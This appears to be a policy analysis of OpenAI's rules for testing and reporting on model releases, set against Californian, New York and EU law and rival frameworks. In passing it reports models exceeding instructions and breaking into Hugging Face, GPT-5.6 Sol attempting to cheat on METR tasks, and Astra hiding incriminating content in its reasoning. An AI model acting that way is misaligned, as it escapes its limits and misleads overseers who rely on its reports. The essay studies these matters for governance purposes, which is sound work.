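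OpenAI's looser wording about change could matter in practice because it mentions only capabilities. A model that had become no more skilled but much more willing to exceed its instructions would qualify for OpenAI's exception but not the Code's. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra differed greatly in that willingness when OpenAI recreated the Hugging Face incident. A serious incident would prompt an update under another part of OpenAI's framework, but the harm might already have happened.

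OpenAI has a partial defence, because the public document only summarises its framework for the EU, and the full version may contain trigger points and justifications that outsiders can't see. OpenAI must also still follow the Code's stricter wording, even though the summary is less exact.

The six-month check will rarely affect OpenAI, because it covers only the company's most capable models and OpenAI replaces those quickly. GPT-5.6 came out in July 2026, so its check would fall due in January 2027, but by November OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. A company that releases a stronger model every two or three months can also often use the exception for a coming release. An older model may stay on sale after it is replaced, and a report on its successor doesn't describe it.

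OpenAI's "light touch" evaluations could be more useful, because the release of an updated model can trigger them. They suit the many small revisions OpenAI makes to its models. In the August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI reran the quick tests and skipped several expensive ones, which is roughly what such an evaluation would involve. But OpenAI says only that it "may" run these evaluations, and it doesn't promise to publish the results.

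The document is weakest on California's requirement about updates. OpenAI never uses the phrase "substantially modified", and the closest passage, on changes that call for a new report, applies only to models subject to the EU AI Act. OpenAI may use the same criteria in California, which would be sensible if it sells the same models in both places, but California requires the framework to describe that policy.

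OpenAI's treatment of internal use also looks narrower than California's. California requires large developers to address catastrophic risk from internal use in general, including the risk that a model evades oversight. OpenAI applies its risk assessment process to internal models "in some cases", and only for risks like a model evading oversight.

These details matter legally because OpenAI has designated this document, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under California law. If OpenAI broke its own rule on which releases to test, it would not necessarily violate its legal framework. But a misleading public statement about how it manages catastrophic risk could still be illegal.

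### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Most large developers have policies like OpenAI's. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compares twelve companies, nine of which specified when or how often they would evaluate models. The usual times were during training, before release and after release.

The comparison includes version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Both companies revise these documents often, so anyone judging a release from late 2026 needs the version in force then. The older versions still show alternatives to OpenAI's rule.

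Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have been fully assessed. Anthropic defined that phrase as either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. In its original framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

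The fourfold and sixfold compute triggers were less sensitive than the twofold one in OpenAI's 2023 framework. Over a tenfold increase in compute, OpenAI would have tested three times and the other developers once. The time triggers were the better idea because they require testing even if nobody has noticed a significant gain, which guards against the gradual drift that can build up through small updates. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has neither kind of trigger.

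The companies' capability thresholds were closer together. Anthropic's lower threshold for weapons was significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, which is nearly OpenAI's definition of High in biology. Google DeepMind's equivalent covered people with low to medium resources and depended on the expected increase in harm. Google DeepMind also kept a category for harmful manipulation, so it would have had more reason than OpenAI to investigate a model as persuasive as GPT-4.5.

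### Three releases under each test

GPT-4.5 is a good test of the legal definitions because OpenAI's own label for it was so uncertain. Interconnects estimated that it took about ten times GPT-4's training compute. The research group Epoch AI has put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the two estimates together imply:

10 × 2 × 10²⁵ = 2 × 10²⁶

GPT-4.5 would count as a frontier model in California and New York unless that figure is at least double the true one. At that figure, it would also be at about 20 times the EU threshold. All three sets of rules took effect after its release in February 2025, so OpenAI broke none of them at launch.

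OpenAI could have contested the EU presumption by pointing to GPT-4.5's weak results in mathematics and programming. It would probably have lost, because the Commission considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold, and GPT-4.5 outperformed OpenAI's other models in factual knowledge and persuasion.

Suppose that Larch took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and Larch Mini, the invented distilled model from earlier, took 8 × 10²⁴. California counts the training that a developer applies to an earlier model, but OpenAI would be training a separate, smaller network on Larch's outputs. The natural reading is that Larch's compute doesn't count toward Larch Mini's total, which leaves Larch Mini far below the threshold. If OpenAI had instead shrunk Larch itself and trained it further, the argument for adding the two figures would be much stronger. Outsiders can't tell which method OpenAI used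 for most of its real small models.

The EU answer is less certain. Larch Mini's own training compute is just under the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. But the Commission mentions distillation as one of the techniques that blur the boundaries of a model, and it deals with this by reading "model" broadly, so it would probably treat Larch Mini as part of Larch's lifecycle. OpenAI could object that a network with its own large pre-training run is a new model.

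The August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of an updated model. If the July version took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, so did the August version, because the original training counts toward the total. OpenAI decides under its own criteria whether the model was "substantially modified". Its published scores hardly changed, which suggests it was not, although OpenAI left out several important tests. Either way, OpenAI's published update probably contains most of what a transparency report would need.

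| Test | GPT-4.5 | Larch Mini | GPT-5.6 Sol, August version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Unclear, because "frontier model" has no definition | Covered if it could plausibly reach a new level | Covered if it could plausibly reach a new level |
| California | Probably a frontier model | Probably not | Frontier if the July version was; new report only if substantially modified |
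| New York, 2025 text | Probably a frontier model, if its compute cost more than $100 million | Yes, if its compute cost more than $5 million and its abilities are similar to Larch's | Depends on compute and cost |
| New York, from January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
| EU AI Act | Presumed to have systemic risk | Probably, as part of Larch's lifecycle | Same model as in July |
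| EU Code of Practice | Full Model Report | Possibly reduced work, if similarly safe | Updated report if the safety case no longer holds |

### What a compute line gets right and wrong

A compute threshold classifies a model before anyone knows how it will perform. The EU expects developers to estimate training compute before the main run begins and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. A count of operations also leaves a company much less room for reinterpretation than test results do. A company that waits for those results, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, may already have planned a launch and so have an interest in how it interprets them.

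Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the state's definition of a frontier model. It has to consider whether developers can apply the definition before training, how simple it is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold is simple and can be applied before training, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. For example, the estimate for GPT-4.5 above relies on guesses about its size and training data, while OpenAI has the actual figure.

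The American and EU thresholds count raw operations, not effective compute, so they also lose precision as methods improve. Suppose developers need only a third as much computation each year to reach a given level of ability. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take about 2.2 × 10²⁵ in two years. It would be just as dangerous but fall below the California and New York thresholds.

The EU's lower threshold could instead cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected only 5 to 15 companies to face systemic-risk duties. In a statement published with the European Commission's text, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or consider measures of capability. Otherwise, a small regulator would have to divide its attention among many models that are nowhere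 near the frontier.

A more basic weakness is that a distilled model's own training compute is a poor guide to what it can do. A developer can spend an enormous amount of computation on a large model and then use relatively little to transfer much of its ability to a small one. New York's 2025 text addressed this with a cost threshold low enough to cover serious commercial models, but the state later removed that threshold.

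Training compute also doesn't measure what a model gains by thinking for longer, as GPT-5.5 did on OpenAI's biochemistry test with the pro setting. A developer could sell a far more powerful setting of an old model without adding to the compute that the law counts. The EU Code lists extra computation per answer as a possible reason to update a report, but only for models that already count as having systemic risk.

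## Checking whether the criterion follows risk or convenience

OpenAI has never defined "frontier model" or "major deployment", so outsiders have to infer its criterion from what it has tested and reported. Critics suspect that OpenAI decides based on convenience, while OpenAI maintains that it decides based on risk. These criteria would lead to different patterns of testing and reporting, and some of the differences are visible in public documents.

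### What each explanation predicts

If OpenAI goes by risk, the depth of its reporting should rise with a model's chance of crossing a High or Critical threshold. OpenAI should give its reason at release, because it needed one to make the decision. It should also treat similar cases alike, so two pro models equally close to a threshold should get similar tests.

If OpenAI goes by convenience, it would probably report less when a launch is rushed, when a model is cheap or a side project, or when calling the model minor helps with marketing. It would probably also give its reasons late, often after complaints, and change them.

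Many releases don't show whether the criterion follows risk or convenience. A flagship is usually both the most capable model and the most publicised, so it is likely to get a long report in either case, just as a small, weak model is likely to get a short one. The informative cases are cheap models close to a threshold and strong models released with little publicity.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company that decides by risk publishes full results for 95% of its flagships, and one that decides by convenience does so for 90%. A full flagship report is then weak evidence that a company decides by risk, because the first company is only 0.95 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.06 times as likely as the second to publish one. If the figures for cheap models near a threshold are 80% and 20%, a full report on such a model is stronger evidence, because the first company is four times as likely to publish it.

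Reviewers should also judge each decision by what OpenAI knew before launch, so a low score obtained later doesn't justify having skipped the test.

### Thirteen releases compared

| Release | OpenAI's label | Ability compared with earlier models | Preparedness tests published | Form of report | Reason given | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | "Not a frontier model", deleted the same day | Behind deep research on most tests, ahead in persuasion | Full set | Full card | No new frontier capabilities | Both |
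| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | "Not a frontier model" | Ahead of GPT-4.5 at coding | None | None at release | Not frontier; fuller reason a month later | Convenience |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | o3 is an example of a frontier model | o3 a generation ahead of o1 | Full set for both | Joint card | Below High | Risk |
| o3-pro, June 2025 | Same underlying model as o3 | Probably ahead of o3 | None | One sentence | The o3 card covers it | Convenience |
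| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High in biology | Slightly ahead of o3 in biology | Full set, plus expert trials | Full card | Precaution | Risk |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Open-weight models | Behind o3 | Biology and cybersecurity, after malicious fine-tuning | Card and research paper | Attackers could retrain the weights | Risk |
| GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, December 2025 and March 2026 | Pro versions | Probably ahead of the Thinking models | None | None | None | Convenience |
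| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | "Most capable agentic coding model yet" | First model High in cybersecurity | Yes, including cybersecurity | Full card | High in cybersecurity | Both |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | Higher setting of GPT-5.5 | Ahead in biochemistry, level on design tasks | Several in biology | Shared card | Tested where the setting could change the risk | Risk |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Fast everyday model | Similar to GPT-5.4 Thinking at hacking | Biology and cybersecurity | Full card | Resembled a High model | Risk |
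| GPT-5.5 Instant updates, May and June 2026 | Better style and helpfulness | Unknown | None | None at release | None | Both |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna update, August 2026 | Updated versions | Similar to July | Many, but not the hardest hacking test | 28-page update | Similar to July | Both |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Most capable model broadly deployed | First model Critical in cybersecurity | Full set | Full card | Met the Critical threshold | Risk |

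Six rows fit risk better, three fit convenience better and four fit both. These releases are not a random sample, so the counts don't show how often each explanation fits OpenAI's releases overall.

Reluctance to do extra work for secondary releases explains the missing reports better than low price does. GPT-4.1 came out days before o3, and the two pro models without reports were stronger settings of models that already had system cards. Low price doesn't explain the gaps because OpenAI tested o4-mini and GPT-5.5 Instant at length but published nothing on the pro models, which were among its most expensive products.

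The pro models are also the best test of whether OpenAI treats similar cases the same way. It tested GPT-5 pro in biology, published nothing for GPT-5.2 Pro or GPT-5.4 Pro, and then tested GPT-5.5 Pro. Risk explains the GPT-5 pro testing well, because GPT-5 was close to the High threshold in biology. But risk is a poor explanation for the lack of published results on GPT-5.2 Pro, because OpenAI's models were then still below High in cybersecurity and OpenAI was planning as though each new one could reach it.

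OpenAI could answer that its usual repeated attempts at each hacking challenge already covered anything a pro setting could do. That may be right, but OpenAI did not publish this explanation, though it could have done so in one sentence.

### "Frontier" as an excuse

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, argued that companies including OpenAI had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports her criticism and cites GPT-4.1 as an example.

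OpenAI first explained the missing GPT-4.1 system card by saying that the model was not frontier, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). A month later, after researchers had complained, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, gave a fuller reason. He said that GPT-4.1 introduced no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as sound) and did not surpass o3, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*.

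That is one of the clearest tests for "frontier" that OpenAI has offered, but it doesn't match the company's earlier practice. GPT-4.5 got a full system card even though it added no new modality either and trailed OpenAI's reasoning models on most preparedness tests. The public also couldn't have applied the test when GPT-4.1 came out, because OpenAI had not yet released o3.

OpenAI has a better defence when it comes to GPT-4.1's actual risk. The system card for o3 and o4-mini reported that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) had found both models below the High threshold in every category. If GPT-4.1 was weaker than o3 at the relevant skills, it was unlikely to cross that threshold. Interconnects' *OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and separating the API from ChatGPT* likewise judged none of OpenAI's recent releases "particularly frontier-shifting".

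The release date also helps OpenAI, because GPT-4.1 came out one day before version 2 of the framework, before its new promise to publish results for major deployments took effect. The older White House pledge might have applied, depending on how one interprets its use of "frontier".

But a model can be weaker than o3 overall and still need a safety report. Simon Willison's Weblog noted on launch day that the GPT-4.1 models beat GPT-4.5 on coding benchmarks. CyberScoop reported that researchers at the security company SplxAI found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as its predecessor to allow misuse. The researchers got better results after spending four to five hours rewriting their instructions to the model as OpenAI recommended. Their findings show that a system card would have helped customers, but not that GPT-4.1 needed preparedness tests, because this kind of misuse falls far short of severe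 harm.

### Promises under pressure

Zach Stein-Perlman writes in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI abandons its safety promises "whenever convenient". Stein-Perlman says the company ignored two commitments in its 2023 framework: to have outsiders audit its evaluations and to test versions of its models fine-tuned for misuse.

Version 2 contains neither promise in that form. OpenAI now offers an outside evaluation only if it decides that a deployment warrants one and a suitable evaluator is available. Stein-Perlman calls this weaker than the old promise but more honest. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, objected to the loss of the fine-tuning promise.

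OpenAI's practice has sometimes been better than its written policy. It trained gpt-oss for misuse as a test, four months after dropping its explicit promise to run such tests, and outside organisations tested GPT-4.5, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.6. These tests don't replace an audit, because an evaluator who tests a model is not checking whether OpenAI's own results are accurate. Stein-Perlman approves of how broadly version 2's testing rule applies, including to significant internal agents.

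Other critics focused on competition. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) links the clause to commercial pressure to release models quickly. Goldman and Kahn report that Gary Marcus, a longtime critic, said in a LinkedIn message that competitive pressure, not safety, governs OpenAI's decisions.

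The clause is less useful as evidence about reporting because it lets OpenAI relax safeguards, not skip tests, and OpenAI would have to make a public statement to use it. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz welcomed that requirement but thought the clause would be easy to abuse, and wanted OpenAI to have to name the rival.

A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is more awkward for OpenAI. Version 2 lists safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) among the requirements for large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. But the description of the danger beside it mentions High cybersecurity ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without human direction. Stein-Perlman had noticed that it was unclear whether a model needed both abilities before the safeguards applied.

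In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI denied breaking its rules and said the requirement applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy. The text can be read that way, but that reading demanded less of OpenAI, which had left the wording unclear since April 2025.

Mowshowitz proposed a useful test of motive, which is whether OpenAI will accept a bad business decision for the sake of safety. Mowshowitz saw no sign of this, and every precaution in version 2 looked like good business. The events of August 2026 come closer to passing the test. OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical and disclosed this a day later in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), before it was certain and almost a month before release. It also paused its largest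 planned reinforcement learning run, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports.

Pausing the run was expensive, but a company worried mainly about its reputation might also have paused it. OpenAI's models had just broken into Hugging Face, and Axios describes growing scrutiny of AI companies after such incidents.

The announcement weakens an earlier concern. Mowshowitz's review of the GPT-5.6 card raised the question of whether OpenAI was trying hard to avoid Critical ratings. The evidence was thin. Mowshowitz believed Anthropic's Mythos model would deserve the rating, but two AI models estimated only a 20% and a 22% chance that it would qualify. If they were right about how OpenAI classifies models, Mowshowitz reasoned, OpenAI must be setting the bar very high. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had raised the possibility of a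 Critical rating for one of its own models.

### A policy without guarantees

The main academic criticism is about the text of the framework, not any particular release. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) sorted the framework's provisions by how strongly they push people to act, from allowing an action to encouraging, requesting or demanding it. They also compared the framework with a list of 24 categories of AI risk.

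They found that the framework requests some evaluation in a small minority of the categories and demands it in none. In their terms, it also allows the chief executive, who appoints the SAG and controls testing resources, to bypass evaluations altogether.

Coggins and colleagues apply a very strict standard, counting a provision as a demand only if nobody can work around it. They point out that the framework is physically just a PDF file. No voluntary policy could meet this standard. Their result supports the claim that the framework guarantees nothing, but it can't show whether OpenAI follows the framework in practice. The researchers acknowledge that they did not examine OpenAI's other safety policies or systematically consider the effects of regulation.

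Two of their supporting points are weaker. They use o1 as an example to argue that version 2 encourages OpenAI to release models with Medium capabilities, but OpenAI released o1 under the 2023 framework, which openly permitted such models. They also write that the chief executive co-leads the board's safety committee, but they cite a 2024 announcement of the committee's creation, which is poor evidence of who led it in September 2025.

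These objections do not refute their point about appointments, which matters for classification because the SAG decides whether the framework covers a doubtful release, and the executive who wants to launch the product appoints its members. Mowshowitz wanted the preparedness team, the SAG, OpenAI's leadership and the board to each have a veto. Stein-Perlman does not expect the SAG or the board to object successfully if leadership wants to go ahead.

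OpenAI's best answer is that someone has to make the final decision, and that its board can reverse it. The company also says plainly that leadership can act without the SAG, and Mowshowitz credits it for being open about this. Since 2026, OpenAI has had legal duties that its leadership cannot waive, though they apply to a different document.

### The case for shorter reports

OpenAI releases models too often to write a full report on each one. It argued in version 2 that frequent releases require tests that scale, with occasional deeper investigations to validate them. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI revised GPT-5.2 Instant to make its tone more measured and put important information first. A laboratory study of that update would have cost a lot and probably found nothing.

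Stein-Perlman, one of OpenAI's critics, partly agrees. He thinks that delaying a release has significant downsides and is usually unnecessary, and that OpenAI has rushed evaluations to finish them before launch. A safety buffer below the threshold would be better. Suppose the indicative threshold on a hacking test is 75%, and OpenAI estimates that small updates and better tools could together add at most 15 points. OpenAI could release minor updates without repeating every test if the last fully tested version scored 50%, but would need new results first if it scored 65%.

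The cost argument is strong for human studies and outside reviews, but weak for automated tests. Mahajan and a co-author spent only $6,000 on their biology tests of GPT-5.2 Pro, and publishing a few scores costs even less. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 in about three pages, and includes unflattering results such as a fall from 46% to 44% in accuracy on short factual questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1* addendum also updates the basic safety scores while carrying over most of the safeguards. A row of preparedness scores would fit easily into documents like these.

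A short report could also state the conditions under which a rating holds. Mowshowitz argues that an evaluation clears a model only under specific conditions, such as no customer fine-tuning and particular safeguards. If OpenAI listed those conditions each time, readers could see when a change required new tests.

OpenAI's cautious ratings are the strongest evidence that it bases its decisions on risk. It treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence, and did the same for Astra in biology although some tests were ambiguous. A High rating obliges OpenAI to build safeguards that can frustrate legitimate customers, so a company guided only by convenience would have used the uncertainty to choose the lower rating.

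But a rating can also be good publicity. Sam Altman announced on 5 February 2026 that OpenAI had its first model rated High in cybersecurity. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* presented the rating, which is a warning, as a milestone in "cyber defense capabilities". Restricting access or delaying a launch is therefore better evidence of caution than the rating alone.

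### An unsettled rule

OpenAI may instead have had no settled rule in early 2025 and become more consistent as its models grew more dangerous and laws took effect. If so, some early reports should be longer than necessary and others should be missing. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 fit this well, because OpenAI gave both the same label but published a system card for only one. OpenAI was also replacing its policy at the time, and it released GPT-4.1, version 2 of the policy and o3 within the same week.

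OpenAI's later practice looks more orderly. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* explains that OpenAI opened a web page for continuing safety results in May 2025 because system cards describe a model only at launch. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card describes a trial in which OpenAI used past conversations, with identifying details removed, to estimate how the model would behave in real use. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded that one day after publishing the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI updated it to describe the safeguards for developers' access.

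By autumn 2026, OpenAI was listing separate documents for GPT-6.1 Terra and for revisions of GPT-6 Sol and Luna. It also disclosed unwelcome findings at launch. Its safety overview for Astra, for example, reported that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information in that reasoning.

The improvement was uneven. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro without a card in March 2026, two months after California's law took effect and one month after the first High rating in cybersecurity. The two updates to GPT-5.5 Instant came later. If OpenAI has become consistent, it did so only around the summer of 2026, too recently to establish a rule. It still hasn't defined its main terms.

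Legal requirements and the danger of the models increased together, so it is hard to tell which caused the improvement. If OpenAI publishes thorough preparedness results for a small model that falls below the legal compute thresholds but is unusually good at hacking, that will favour risk as the explanation. If it documents large models carefully and neglects small dangerous ones, the law will be the better explanation.

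### Decisions that OpenAI does not publish

The largest gap in the evidence concerns the SAG's decisions about scope. OpenAI often reports the group's conclusion when it publishes a card, as it did for o3, but it usually publishes nothing about the decision when the SAG finds that the framework doesn't cover a release. The public therefore mostly sees the cases in which OpenAI decided to test.

Outsiders can't tell which of several things happened with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI may have run every test, found low scores and judged the launch too minor for a report. The SAG may have considered the release and ruled it out of scope. Or the product team may never have asked whether a report was needed. The first would fit the risk explanation reasonably well, while the last would be a serious failure of the process.

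Outsiders also cannot tell how often leadership has overruled the SAG, whether a launch date shortened the tests, or whether staff wrote down their reasons before or after deciding. Employees who have requested the SAG's summaries may know some of this, and regulators may know more from confidential reports.

Publishing more scores would not settle every dispute. METR made a task-length estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, as it had for GPT-4.5. According to Mowshowitz, the result was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Given that result, reasonable people could disagree about how much the model might speed up AI research.

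With a short public log, OpenAI would answer the questions about scope. For each release, it could list the last fully tested version, which tests it ran or skipped, and who made the decision, when, and why. The log would not need to include dangerous details.
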